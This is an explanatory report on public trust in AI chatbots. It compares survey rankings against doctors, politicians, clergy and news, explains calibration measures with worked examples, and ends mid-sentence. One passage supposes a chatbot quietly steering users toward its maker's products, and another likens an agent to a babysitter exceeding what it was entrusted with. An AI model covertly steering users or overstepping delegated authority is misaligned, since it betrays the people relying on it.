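# Public trust in AI chatbots compared with human institutions, and whether it matches their reliability

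## What does calibrated trust in a chatbot mean?

Public trust in AI chatbots is ordinary people's willingness to accept answers from programs such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, or to let those programs act for them, without checking. Polling organisations now measure it alongside trust in doctors, scientists, politicians and religious leaders. Psychologists and computer scientists study whether people's confidence in chatbots matches how often the chatbots are right.

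Trust in a chatbot is calibrated when it matches the chatbot's reliability, so finding out whether the public's trust is calibrated requires measuring both. Two polls disagree about how much people trust chatbots. In 2025, the Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* ranked chatbots above elected representatives and above faith and community leaders, with only family doctors and public research institutions ranked higher. Ipsos (2026) polled people in 31 countries and found that, on average, only 23% called AI chatbots trustworthy, while 40% called them untrustworthy. Differences in samples and question wording probably explain part of the gap. Even if the two polls had agreed, their trust figures could not show whether people trusted chatbots too much, too little or about right, because those figures don't measure how reliable chatbots are.

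The chatbots in this report run on large language models. These are neural networks, programs with billions of adjustable numbers, that developers train on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Developers also train the model on examples of what people want from an assistant, and many current chatbots search the web or reason at length before they reply. These additions have made chatbots right far more often, but text that the model rates as probable can still be false.

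Researchers call a chatbot's plausible but factually wrong output hallucinations. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, trace them to flawed training data, a mismatch between what training rewards and what users expect, and the way models select words. They also cite theoretical work showing that no model can be correct on every possible input. Wrong answers read much like right ones. A stranger who doesn't know the way to the station will often hesitate, which warns the person asking, but a chatbot's prose may be just as smooth when it is wrong. In the experiments that Ryser and colleagues review, readers gave more credit to fluent, well-structured text whether or not it was accurate, and references raised their trust even when the references were invented, at least until someone looked them up.

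### Trust, reliance and reliability

A source's reliability is how often it is right on a particular kind of question. The kind must be specified because a chatbot or a doctor may be excellent at one and poor at another. In principle, a researcher can measure reliability without any users, with a list of questions and an answer key. Trust is a user's willingness to accept what the source offers without checking it. Reliance is acting on the source's advice, whatever the user says about trusting it.

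The definition of trust most widely used by researchers comes from management studies. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the person trusting, whether or not that person can monitor or control them. Vulnerability is essential to this definition. Someone who checks every chatbot answer in a textbook before using it risks little beyond wasted time, so they don't need to trust the chatbot. Mayer and colleagues also insist that predictability is not enough for trust. A boss who always punishes employees for bringing bad news is predictable, but that doesn't make employees more willing to bring it.

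Lee and See, two engineers at the University of Iowa, define trust as an attitude in *Trust in automation* (2004). Beliefs about a machine shape this attitude, which shapes an intention, which leads to reliance on the machine if circumstances allow. They object to treating trust as an intention because workload, lack of time, the effort of switching the machine on and operators' confidence in their own skill also affect what people intend and do. In what follows, the difference between trust and reliance matters much more than whether trust is an attitude or a willingness. A person who cannot afford a doctor may act on a chatbot's medical advice while doubting it, and a good programmer may think a chatbot's code is sound but still prefer to write the program alone. Heavy use of chatbots is therefore weak evidence that people trust them, and people's saying they distrust chatbots is weak evidence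 that they ignore them.

Mayer and colleagues group the reasons one person trusts another under ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability means competence in a specific domain, so colleagues may trust a technician with an analysis but not with an important customer. Benevolence is the extent to which the trusted party seems to want to do good to the truster, apart from any selfish profit motive. Integrity is the perception that the trusted party keeps to principles the truster finds acceptable. In their example, a mentor who knows the company well and deals honestly with everyone may still pass on a junior colleague's confessed mistakes if that helps the firm, because the mentor may feel no particular attachment to the junior. A well-meaning mentor who does not understand the company can also do real damage. Mayer and colleagues also include the truster's own propensity to trust, which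 varies from person to person and matters most when there is no evidence yet about the other party.

The list applies unevenly to chatbots. Ability applies easily, since it means being right or doing a task well. For machines in general, Lee and See use a parallel list: performance (what the machine does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Purpose corresponds to benevolence, but the motives belong to the designers rather than the machine. The Collective Intelligence Project asked people how far they trusted chatbots to act in their best interests, which is mostly a question about benevolence, so a respondent could report high trust and still expect many factual mistakes.

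### Can anyone trust a machine?

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier argued that trusting people means depending on their good will towards oneself, whereas merely relying on them can mean depending on their habits, fears or greed. Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they would have been disappointed but not betrayed. Baier also wrote that "We can still rely where we no longer trust." After someone has poisoned food on a shop's shelves, for example, customers may keep buying there because they have no other shop.

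If that is what trust is, a chatbot seems more like the clock than like a friend. Nobody has shown that chatbots have good will, so users can rely on one and be disappointed by it, but saying that they trust it would be a mistake or a figure of speech. The definition in Mayer and colleagues supports the same conclusion, since it covers only a party that the truster perceives as acting with volition. *The Problem of Trust*, a more recent philosophical essay, also separates trust from mere reliance, but allows that trust may essentially involve reliance.

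Lee and See take the opposite view. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, and they state that the agent may be a piece of automation. They base this on evidence that people respond to technology socially, that researchers can measure people's trust in it consistently, and that people tend to rely on automation they trust and reject automation they do not. Philosophers also apply the word to more than individuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats trust between persons as the dominant model but also lists work on trust in groups, institutions, governments and science, and it is not obvious that a government has good will in the same sense as a friend.

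The two positions are closer than they seem. Mayer and colleagues require only that the truster perceive volition, and some users do perceive it in a chatbot, rightly or wrongly. Every commercial chatbot also has a company behind it, and the people who run that company do have motives. If they made the chatbot quietly steer users towards the company's products, those users could fairly complain of betrayal, whether or not the chatbot itself has volition.

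Calibration doesn't require settling this dispute, because an answer about a drug dose is right or wrong whether or not "trust" is the proper word for taking it at face value. Baier suggests treating trust as a relation with three places: A trusts B with some valued thing C. The question "Do you trust chatbots?" leaves out C, so one person may be thinking of recipes and another of a pension. Specifying C matters even more when a chatbot acts for someone, such as by sending messages or spending money, because whoever takes charge of C also gets some discretion over it. Baier's example is a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and starts painting. The babysitter may mean well but has still acted in an untrustworthy way, by taking on more than the parents handed over.

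### From well-placed trust to calibration

In *How to trust intelligently*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2013) argues that sensible people want to trust those who deserve trust and mistrust those who deserve mistrust. O'Neill therefore rejects the aim of simply increasing trust, which public discussion often treats as the cure for low trust. For O'Neill, trust is well placed when it concerns matters in which the other party is reliable, competent and honest. In the accompanying talk, which VoiceTube transcribed, O'Neill gives the example of people who handed their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff. They trusted too much, and a campaign to raise trust would not have helped them. On this view, chatbots' rank just below family doctors and their score of 23% are neither good nor bad in themselves.

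Lee and See make this idea measurable by defining calibration as the correspondence between a person's trust in a machine and the machine's capabilities. Overtrust is trust that exceeds those capabilities. They call the opposite error distrust, but Ryser and colleagues prefer "undertrust" for chatbots because it draws attention to the benefits that an overcautious user misses. Lee and See illustrate both errors with older machines. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators distrusted automated controllers and rejected them, losing some of the benefits the controllers could have provided.

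Lee and See also describe a property called resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. When resolution is poor, large differences in what the machine can do produce only small differences in trust. Research on chatbots uses a similar idea called discrimination, the ability to be more confident in a source's right answers than in its wrong ones.

To quantify trust, researchers usually replace it with confidence, a probability that can be compared with a score. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) use "human confidence" for a person's estimate of the chance that a chatbot's answer is correct, judging only from its wording. But confidence leaves out a person's willingness to rely on an answer without checking it, which can depend on the stakes. One participant in the survey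 by Ryser and colleagues put trust in the information at 100% when a mistake would not matter and at 70 to 80% when the answer had to be correct. These figures make no sense as probabilities, because the stakes do not change how likely the answer is to be right, but they are reasonable as measures of that willingness.

Suppose, then, that a user gives each of a chatbot's answers a probability of being right, and that a researcher later marks the answers. The simplest measure compares two averages:

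overconfidence = mean confidence − accuracy

Overconfidence is a user's mean confidence in the chatbot's answers minus accuracy, the share of answers that are right. A positive result indicates overtrust and a negative one undertrust. The measure's weakness is that errors in opposite directions cancel. If a user is 100% confident in 50 answers and 60% confident in another 50, and 40 in each batch are right, mean confidence and accuracy are both 80%. Overconfidence is then zero, although the user's confidence was 20 points too high on the first batch and 20 points too low on the second.

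Expected calibration error avoids the cancelling. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence (say 50 to 60%, 60 to 70% and so on), takes the gap between confidence and accuracy within each bin, ignores its sign, and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight in proportion to the number of answers in it:

expected calibration error = sum over all bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |mean confidence in the bin − accuracy in the bin|

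For the user just described, the measure is 0.20, where zero is perfect. Steyvers and colleagues point out that it shows the size of the error but not its direction, so a researcher who wants to know whether people trust too much or too little must also report overconfidence.

Discrimination needs a measure of its own, and the usual one is the area under the curve. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random. The area is the probability that the user was more confident in the right one, with a tie counting as half:

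area = (pairs in which the right answer got more confidence + half the tied pairs) ÷ all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

Guessing would give a value of 0.5, and 1 is perfect. (The formula that Steyvers and colleagues print gives no credit for ties, but their reading of 0.5 as chance requires half credit for them.) The name comes from a graph that shows what happens when a user accepts only answers above some level of confidence and then gradually lowers that level. The graph plots the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted, and the measure is the area under the curve.

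### Three users of the same chatbot

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. User A knows that about 20 answers are wrong but not which ones, and so is 80% confident in every answer. User A's overconfidence and expected calibration error are both zero. But the area under the ROC curve is 0.5, because User A is no more confident in the right answers than in the wrong ones.

User B is 95% confident in 60 of the answers, and 57 of those (95%) are right. User B is 57.5% confident in the other 40, and 23 of those (57.5%) are right. Calibration is therefore perfect within each group, and mean confidence is again 80%. There are 80 × 20 = 1,600 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer got the higher confidence in 57 × 17 = 969 of them, the two tied in 562, and the wrong answer got the higher confidence in 69. Counting each tie as half, the area is (969 + 281) ÷ 1,600,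 or about 0.78.

User C is 95% confident in every answer. Mean confidence is 15 points higher than accuracy, so User C overtrusts the chatbot. The area is 0.5 because User C, like User A, is equally confident in right and wrong answers.

Whether the difference between A and B matters in practice depends on how they use their confidence. Suppose that checking an answer takes one unit of effort and always exposes a mistake, and that missing a mistake is as bad as spending ten units. It is then worth checking any answer with more than a 10% chance of being wrong. User A checks all 100 answers, for a total of 100 units. User B checks only the 40 doubtful ones and misses three mistakes among the rest, for a total of 40 + 30 = 70 units. User C sees no reason to check anything and misses all 20 mistakes, for a total of 200 units.

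| User | Confidence | Overconfidence | Expected calibration error | Area under the curve | Cost of checks and mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 80% in all 100 answers | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 100 |
| B | 95% in 60, 57.5% in 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.78 | 70 |
| C | 95% in all 100 answers | 15 points | 0.15 | 0.50 | 200 |

Undertrust also causes losses, though the figures above don't show it. If the loss from an undetected mistake is lowered to four units, User A does best to accept every answer unchecked, for a total loss of 80 units. Someone who was only 60% confident in every answer would still check all 100 and lose 100 units.

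### A whole source and a single answer

If a pollster asked how often the chatbot is right, User A and User B would both give the correct figure. They differ only in how they trust particular answers. Calibration can therefore be judged both overall and answer by answer, and a person can be well calibrated at one level but not the other.

At the level of the source, trust is calibrated when overall confidence in a chatbot fits its record. This level matters when someone decides whether to ask a chatbot or a doctor, and polls that compare chatbots with professions measure trust at this level. Much of people's trust in professionals is based on their role. Lee and See note that people trust engineers they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the title. A chatbot's reliability, by contrast, varies with the kind of question, and it can change when developers replace the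 model behind a familiar brand name, so experience with last year's version may mislead in either direction. Lee and See name two kinds of sensitivity that a user would need. Functional specificity means that trust follows the capabilities of a machine's particular functions, and temporal specificity means that it follows changes in capability over time. If someone trusts a chatbot equally on spelling and tax law, their trust has low functional specificity, even if it happens to match the chatbot's average reliability.

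A user has to decide whether to believe each individual answer, such as one about a drug or a deadline. The chatbot's overall accuracy, 80% in the example, gives a starting estimate. To improve on it, the user needs clues, such as what they already know, whether a cited page exists and supports the claim, and how confident the wording sounds. Discrimination measures how well people use these clues, and experimenters test it by asking people how likely each answer is to be correct.

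In the research on trust between people that Lee and See reviewed, general trust did not seem to be reliably related to trust in a specific party. If the same holds for chatbots, a person who tells a pollster that chatbots are untrustworthy may still accept a chatbot's next answer without checking it.

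## Where do chatbots rank against officials, experts and clergy?

Four surveys from 2025 and 2026 covered both chatbots and human sources of advice or information. Each measured a slightly different kind of trust, so the wording of the questions matters as much as the scores.

### The four surveys

The highest reported levels of public trust in chatbots come from the Global Dialogues, online sessions that the Collective Intelligence Project holds with about 1,000 people at a time. The 2025 rounds had 986 participants in March, 1,058 and 1,065 in two rounds that the project dates to May, and 1,032 in August. Participants come from around 70 countries and form what the project calls a "stratified representative sample". About 15 people per country is enough to describe the whole group but far too few to rank chatbots within any one country. Participants answer through Remesh, a platform for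 structured group discussion, according to Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*. The project asked them how much they trusted or distrusted chatbots, and various people and institutions, to act in their best interests.

Ipsos, a polling company, has a much larger sample. Its 2026 index covers 23,537 adults interviewed online in 31 countries, or roughly 760 per country. As in the 2024 edition, Ipsos (2024), respondents rate the trustworthiness of different types of people on a five-point scale, and Ipsos reports the shares who rate each type as trustworthy and untrustworthy. Ipsos added chatbots to the list in 2026. That year, 23% of respondents rated them trustworthy, 40% rated them untrustworthy, and 37% took neither side.

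For *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 adults in Britain in December 2025 through Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in studies. Participants rated how much they trusted the accuracy of information from AI chatbots, experts, friends and family, online search, newspapers and television, and social media, on a four-point scale from "not at all" to "very much". Each participant rated these sources on two topics picked at random from six (climate change, elections, health, legal matters, personal relationships and public services), so about 670 people answered for each topic. People who had never used a chatbot also rated chatbots.

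The Digital News Report 2026, from the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at the University of Oxford, puts trust in news at 37% and trust in chatbots' answers at 20% across 48 markets (mostly countries).

| Survey | Sample | What people rated | Above chatbots | Chatbots | Below chatbots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Global Dialogues, Collective Intelligence Project | 2025, about 1,000 people a round, around 70 countries | Acting in people's best interests | Family doctors, public research institutions | 50 to 58% trust them, depending on the report | Faith and community leaders (44%), elected officials (28%), civil servants, corporations |
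| Trustworthiness Index, Ipsos | 2026, 23,537 adults online, 31 countries | Being trustworthy | Doctors (58%), scientists (57%), teachers (53%), tech entrepreneurs (31%), business leaders (24%) | 23% trustworthy, 40% untrustworthy | Advertising executives (15%), social media influencers (14%), politicians (13%) |
| Enock and Margetts | December 2025, 2,002 UK adults online | Accuracy of information on six topics | Experts, online search, usually friends and family | 38 to 71% trust them at least somewhat, depending on the topic | Newspapers and television, social media |
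| Digital News Report, Reuters Institute | 2026, 48 markets | Trust in news and in chatbots' answers | News overall (37%) | 20% | |

### Politicians, and the 58% headline

Politicians rank below chatbots in both surveys that asked about them. In the Ipsos index, the gap is ten points on trust and much wider on distrust. Voronoi's *Ranked* (2026), which charts the Ipsos data, gives politicians a net score of −48, the share who call them trustworthy minus the share who call them untrustworthy. The same calculation gives −17 for chatbots, so more people distrust them than trust them. In France, Ipsos' *Médecins, politiques, IA : à qui les Français font-ils confiance ?* (2026) reports that 15% trusted AI agents, 8% trusted politicians and 70% trusted doctors. In the United States, Ipsos' *Professions Americans do and don't trust* (2026) reports that politicians came last and chatbots also scored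 very low.

The best-known figure comes from the Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues. *How the World Lives with AI*, the project's summary of the year's findings, states that "58% of people trust AI chatbots more than elected representatives." The project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* repeats the claim, and CleanTechnica's *Study suggests people trust AI more that government and social media* (August 2026) called the conclusion "rather startling".

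Tech and Social Cohesion reports that in the fourth round of the Dialogues, 58% of participants trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28% trusted elected officials to do so. Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025) gives the same two numbers. These are separate ratings, so the 58% is almost certainly not the share who trusted chatbots more than their representatives, as the sentence literally says. It is the share who trusted chatbots, including anyone who also trusted officials.

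The two ratings do put a floor under the number the headline promises. Suppose that everyone who trusted elected officials also trusted chatbots, which is the largest overlap possible. The people who trusted chatbots but not officials would then be

58% − 28% = 30%

of participants. With no overlap at all, they would be the full 58%. If the two answers had nothing to do with each other, the share would be 0.58 × 0.72, or about 42%. It is probably lower than that, because some people are readier than others to trust anyone, and they would tend to give both a good rating.

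Even this doesn't quite settle how many people trust chatbots *more* than elected officials. Someone who was neutral about chatbots and distrusted elected officials also trusts chatbots more, as does someone who trusted both but chatbots more strongly. Counting these people could push the total above 58%. The headline could be too high, too low or about right, and checking would require comparing each participant's two answers. The published figures support a slightly different but still striking finding, that about twice as many people in that round trusted chatbots as trusted elected officials.

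The 58% is also the top of a range. Zarinah Agnew, the project's research director, puts trust in chatbots at 56.6%. *How the World Lives with AI* gives 55% a few lines below its headline, in a comparison with AI companies. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support*, the figure is 50%, which a note describes as summed across the rounds of March, May and August 2025. Those rounds had 3,076 participants between them. If the project simply pooled their answers, and if 58% is right for the 1,058 people in the May round, then trust among the other 2,018 must have averaged

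(0.50 × 3,076 − 0.58 × 1,058) ÷ 2,018 ≈ 46%.

A 12-point gap between rounds is too big to be chance, since a random sample of 1,000 people is usually within about three points of the truth. Either trust jumped in May and fell back by August, or the project counted the answers differently in different posts. These figures can't support an estimate much more precise than "between half and three fifths".

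A smaller share, about 37% according to Agnew, thought that AI could decide better for them than the people who represent them in government.

### Civil servants and judges

Chatbots outrank elected politicians more clearly than they outrank other officials. The Global Dialogues also place chatbots above civil servants, but the Ipsos index places them below. In 2026, according to Voronoi, civil servants had a net score of −9 on the index, compared with −17 for chatbots and −37 for government ministers.

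Judges do better still. In the 2024 edition of the index, which covered 32 countries, 38% called judges trustworthy and 30% untrustworthy. For civil servants the figures were 28% and 32%. Comparing these results with a chatbot score from 2026 is a little rough, but scores on the index change slowly. Doctors scored 58% in both years, scientists went from 56% to 57% and politicians from 15% to 13%. A fall from 38% to the chatbots' 23% would be unusually large.

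People also seem to think better of public bodies than of the politicians who run them. The OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026) covers 33 member countries, most of them wealthy democracies, and five candidates for membership. On average across the member countries, 40% of people reported high or moderately high trust in their national government, and 43% reported low or no trust. Courts, police, local government and the civil service tended to score significantly higher than the national government. These figures can't be compared directly with the chatbot scores, because they cover institutions rather than types of people and use a different answer scale. But they suggest that the public's view of politicians differs from its view of officials in general.

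Trust can differ widely between professions in the same country. In Britain, Ipsos' *Veracity Index 2025* (2025), a telephone poll of 1,022 adults, found that 78% trusted judges to tell the truth, 52% trusted civil servants and 9% trusted politicians. A chatbot trusted by half the British public would rank well below judges, about level with civil servants and far above politicians. Chileans trust judges much less than Britons do. La Prensa Austral's *Encuesta Ipsos* (2026), a newspaper report on the 2026 index, found that 56% distrust judges, 62% distrust ministers and 72% distrust politicians.

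### Clergy

Agnew reports that 56.6% of participants in the Global Dialogues trusted chatbots to act in their best interests, while 44.2% trusted faith and community leaders to do so. About 29% distrusted the leaders, 13.3 points more than the 15.5% who distrusted chatbots. This suggests that more people trust the intentions of chatbots than those of clergy, though the question also covered community leaders, and participants without a religion may have been thinking of someone like the head of a residents' association. If the 50% figure for chatbots is the better one, their lead shrinks to about six points.

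Ipsos asks about clergy and priests separately, and they probably rank ahead of chatbots. In the 2024 index, 29% of respondents called them trustworthy and 38% untrustworthy, a net score of −9. That is close to the score for journalists and eight points above the chatbots' −17 two years later. The claim that chatbots have overtaken religious leaders therefore rests on one series of surveys with a blended category, and Ipsos's larger survey suggests the opposite.

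Averages across dozens of countries obscure large differences in how much people trust clergy. The British telephone poll found that 55% trusted clergy or priests to tell the truth, while in Chile 54% distrusted them. In the United States, Good Faith Media's *Survey Finds Americans' Trust in Clergy Is at an All-Time Low* reports that 27% rated the honesty of clergy as high in 2025, down from 56% in the early 2000s, the largest fall of any profession in the survey. White respondents were more likely to give clergy a high rating (33%) than people of colour (18%).

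In Gallup's ratings of professional ethics, 27% of Americans rated clergy high, slightly more than rated them low. People could also rate a profession's standards as average, so the figure does not mean that nearly three quarters of Americans distrust their pastors. By contrast, a majority gave members of Congress low ratings.

*Every now and then I catch myself saying 'thank you'* (Ghauri, 2026), a short blog post by a developer of AI agents, cites a poll in which one in three Americans trusted their chatbot as much as their priest. Among Generation Z (roughly, people born between the late 1990s and the early 2010s), the figure was two in five. These figures are second-hand. They are also hard to interpret, because someone who trusts neither could say they trust the two equally, and so could someone who trusts both completely. The higher figure among Generation Z may simply reflect less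 trust in priests.

None of the four main surveys asked people whom they would trust on a religious question. The British study comes closest, but it measured use rather than trust, and someone who relies on a chatbot to find a verse of scripture might still want a priest at a deathbed. A quarter of people who used chatbots at least weekly said they had deep and meaningful conversations with them at least occasionally. The questionnaire gave exchanging thoughts about religion and morality as an example, but conversations about music and politics also counted, so the share who discuss faith is presumably smaller.

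### Doctors and other experts

Doctors lead chatbots by 35 points in the Ipsos index and by 55 points in its French results. The Global Dialogues also put family doctors above chatbots, although their ranking is otherwise very favourable to chatbots. The two surveys agree about science too, although one asked about scientists and the other about public research institutions.

Enock and Margetts asked people to rate an expert in the relevant field, such as a health expert for health questions and a legal expert for legal ones. People trusted the experts more than chatbots on all six topics. Still, most people trusted chatbots' information at least somewhat on public services (70.8%, the highest figure), legal matters (69.0%) and health (66.9%). The figure for personal relationships was by far the lowest, at 37.6%.

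Most of those who trusted chatbots did so only "somewhat". On health, 18.0% trusted them "very much", and on elections 15.6% did. The figure was highest for climate change, at 24.4%, the only topic on which chatbots outscored friends and family. Someone who trusts a source "somewhat" may well intend to check what it tells them, so we can't tell from these answers how many people would act on a chatbot's advice about a medicine without asking a pharmacist.

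After allowing for age, sex, education and politics, the odds of trusting chatbots were 3.3 to 4.5 times as high for people who used them at least weekly as for everyone else. Use may build trust, or people who distrust chatbots may avoid them. Age had a smaller and less expected effect. The odds of trusting chatbots on health, law and elections were 12 to 14% higher for each extra decade of age, although among weekly users, younger people were more likely to use chatbots for every purpose in the survey.

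Some health surveys ask about comfort instead of trust. Digital Watch's *People show growing comfort with AI for counselling and teaching* describes a survey of nearly 31,000 adults in 35 countries, in which 61% said they would be comfortable using ChatGPT for mental health support. The figure for the United Kingdom was 41%. Being comfortable with a chatbot doesn't mean preferring it, and many of these people might choose a therapist if they could see one soon.

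Enock and Margetts similarly argue that, for information in general, people may turn to a source they trust enough, because it is quick and always available, instead of one they trust more but can't easily reach. Consistent with this, their results show that people trusted chatbots least for relationship advice, yet 31% of weekly users went to them at least occasionally for personal and emotional support, including help with relationship problems. Doctors can therefore remain more trusted than chatbots in polls even as patients take some of their questions to chatbots instead.

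### News media

The survey results conflict most clearly on news. In the British study, people trusted chatbots more than newspapers and television on every topic, including elections. In the Digital News Report, trust in news was almost twice as high as trust in chatbots' answers.

The Ipsos figures are consistent with the Digital News Report, but the gap is smaller. In 2024, 27% of people called journalists trustworthy and 30% called television newsreaders trustworthy, both slightly above the 23% who later said the same of chatbots. The job title also affects these answers. In the British telephone poll, 45% trusted newsreaders to tell the truth and only 26% trusted journalists, though many newsreaders are journalists.

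Trust in news fell in 29 of the 48 markets in 2026, according to the University of Oxford, and the overall level was the lowest since the Reuters Institute began measuring it in 2015. GMA Network, a Philippine broadcaster, reported from the same study that in the five countries where trust in news fell the most, ratings of individual news brands dropped much less than trust in news overall. People may be losing faith in the media in general while still trusting the programmes they watch regularly. If so, a survey that compares chatbots with newspapers and television in general is comparing them with a category that people trust less than the outlets they use.

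Chatbots are also still a minor source of news. Weekly use of them for news rose from 7% to 10%, so most people who rate chatbots' answers in a news survey have little experience of getting news from them. GIJN's *'Unsettled Time'* (2026), an investigative journalism network's article about the report, predicts that people will trust the news they see even less as they move to social media and chatbots, which it describes as less trustworthy.

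The categories are starting to overlap. Online search outscored chatbots in the British study, but search engines now often put an AI-written summary above their links, so someone who trusts "Google" may be trusting a language model. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026*, based on a survey in nine countries, describes a shift "from standalone tools to information infrastructure" in its subtitle. As that shift continues, people will find it harder to tell pollsters which of these sources they trust.

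### The chatbot and its maker

In the Global Dialogues, people trusted chatbots far more than the companies that build them. Agnew reports that 56.6% of participants trusted chatbots and 15.5% distrusted them, while 34.6% trusted AI companies and 36.9% distrusted them. At least 22% of participants must therefore have trusted chatbots without trusting AI companies. The project found the same pattern in three separate rounds, so one unusual sample doesn't explain it.

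However, some of the 22-point gap may come from the wording of the questions. Participants said whether chatbots would act in their best interests and whether AI companies would "do what is right". A person could think that a company wrongs artists or uses too much electricity and still expect its chatbot to give honest advice about a rash.

Ipsos, however, found that people trusted tech entrepreneurs more than chatbots. Tech entrepreneurs, also new to the list in 2026, ranked ninth of 22 groups. They were trusted by 31% of people and distrusted by 25%, a net score of +6, compared with −17 for chatbots. Fewer people (24%) trusted business leaders in general. In the Global Dialogues, by contrast, AI companies scored lower than traditional corporations.

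The two results can both be true, because "tech entrepreneurs" includes many people who have nothing to do with chatbots. Someone in India or Indonesia may think first of the founder of a payments app. Tech entrepreneurs are trusted much less in the United States, where the best-known AI executives live. There, 22% called them trustworthy and 38% untrustworthy, nearly the same as the worldwide figures for chatbots. In August 2026, the headline of Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) also described the makers of AI as less trusted than AI itself. The Ipsos result is a good reason not to treat "people trust the tool but not its maker" as a general rule, but it is weaker evidence about AI companies in particular, since Ipsos didn't ask about them.

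Another common method, asking people whether they trust each AI brand to do the right thing, can't detect the gap. Respondents may be thinking of the program on their phone, the firm behind it or the firm's chief executive, and their answers don't show which. *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026), written for the polling company Morning Consult, measures trust in AI mainly this way.

### Agreement and conflict

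The surveys differ so much in sample and wording that their results match on little beyond the top and bottom of the ranking. Doctors and scientists, or the institutions that scientists work for, rank above chatbots in both international rankings, and specialists rank above chatbots in Britain on every topic. Politicians rank below chatbots in both surveys that included them.

The surveys disagree about the middle of the ranking. Clergy and civil servants are trusted less than chatbots in the Global Dialogues but probably more in the Ipsos index. The news media are trusted less than chatbots in Enock and Margetts' study but more in the Digital News Report. The surveys also disagree about the overall level of trust in chatbots, which is 20% in the Digital News Report, 23% in the Ipsos index, 50 to 58% in the Global Dialogues, and 63 to 71% in Britain on every topic except relationships.

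## Why do surveys of trust disagree?

The widest disagreement is in Britain. Tobitt (2026) reports in *Publishing trends for 2026* that only 6% of Britons in the Digital News Report 2026 said they trusted AI chatbots' answers. Enock and Margetts found that 63% trusted chatbots at least somewhat for information about elections. Both surveys ran online, one in December 2025 and the other in January and February 2026, so a change in public opinion can't explain the gap of 57 percentage points. Most of the gap must come from what the researchers asked, how they counted the answers and whom they reached.

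### What people were rating

The surveys asked people to judge different qualities: accuracy in Enock and Margetts' study, acting in people's best interests in the Global Dialogues, and trustworthiness, which respondents could interpret as they liked, in the Ipsos index. Someone could, without contradiction, think that chatbots usually get facts right, suspect that the companies behind them want to sell something, and hesitate to call any computer program trustworthy. None of these surveys tested two of the wordings on the same people, so the results don't show how much the wording alone affected the answers.

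The effect of the topic is easier to measure. In Enock and Margetts' study, which used one scale throughout, changing only the topic shifted trust in chatbots by up to 33 points. The 6% in the Digital News Report is for news, and a voter who would ask a chatbot how to register may not want its account of a debate. Few Britons trust news in general, either. According to the Reuters Institute's *United Kingdom* (2026), 30% trust the news, down five points from a year earlier, and 73% distrust news on social media.

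Small differences in wording also matter. The Global Dialogues asked about "your" chatbot and the "family doctor", while Ipsos asked about AI chatbots and doctors in general. People choose their own chatbot and often their own doctor, and they tend to drop the ones they dislike. The same may be true of news, where ratings of individual brands held up better in 2026 than trust in news overall.

A question about "your chatbot" also makes most sense to people who have one, and they are the more trusting group. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that across 48 markets, 44% of chatbot users trust the news they get from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. Unless a survey explains the term, people who don't use chatbots may picture something else, such as the program that handles complaints on a bank's website. Enock and Margetts gave their participants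 a description and a list of examples, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and told them to leave out voice assistants such as Alexa.

### Where trust starts on the scale

Enock and Margetts' four-point scale had no neutral option, and fewer than 1% chose "prefer not to say", so almost everyone leaned one way or the other. The 63% who trusted chatbots on elections combines the 47.4% who chose "somewhat" and the 15.6% who chose "very much". If only "very much" counted as trust, the figure would be 47 points lower. No other cause could explain so much of the British gap.

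Other pollsters offer a neutral answer. When the Reuters Institute asks about individual news brands, for instance, it uses a scale from 0 to 10 on which 5 means neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy. It counts scores of 6 to 10 as trust, 0 to 4 as distrust, and 5 as neither. On a scale like that, 5 is an obvious choice for someone who has never tried what they are rating.

The Ipsos index gives an idea of how many people a neutral option can absorb. Suppose that Ipsos had made the 37% who took neither side choose. If they had split in the same proportion as the 23% who called chatbots trustworthy and the 40% who called them untrustworthy, trust would have been

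23 ÷ (23 + 40) ≈ 37%,

which is 14 points above the published figure. If they had split evenly, it would have been about 42%. The extremes are 23% and 60%, and the upper one is close to the results of the Global Dialogues and the British study. People in the middle may also differ from the rest. Many of them probably have no firm opinion, and a pollster who removes the midpoint turns their shrug into an opinion for or against.

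### Who answered

Enock and Margetts drew their sample from Prolific, an opt-in panel. The sample matches the British population on age, gender and region, but not on experience with chatbots. In the sample, 92.7% had used one, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos survey of Britain for the BBC, which Enock and Margetts cite. About 68% of the sample used one at least weekly (73.4% of those who had ever used one), compared with 35% in the BBC survey. Enock and Margetts warn that panel members are likely to be more digitally engaged than the public, and 89% of their participants rated their own digital skills as good or very good.

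This matters because weekly users were much readier to trust chatbots. On elections, their odds of doing so were 3.27 times those of other participants. Odds are the chance of something happening divided by the chance of it not happening, so this figure does not mean that three times as many weekly users trusted chatbots. Together with the overall figure of 63%, it implies that roughly 72% of weekly users and 44% of other people trusted them:

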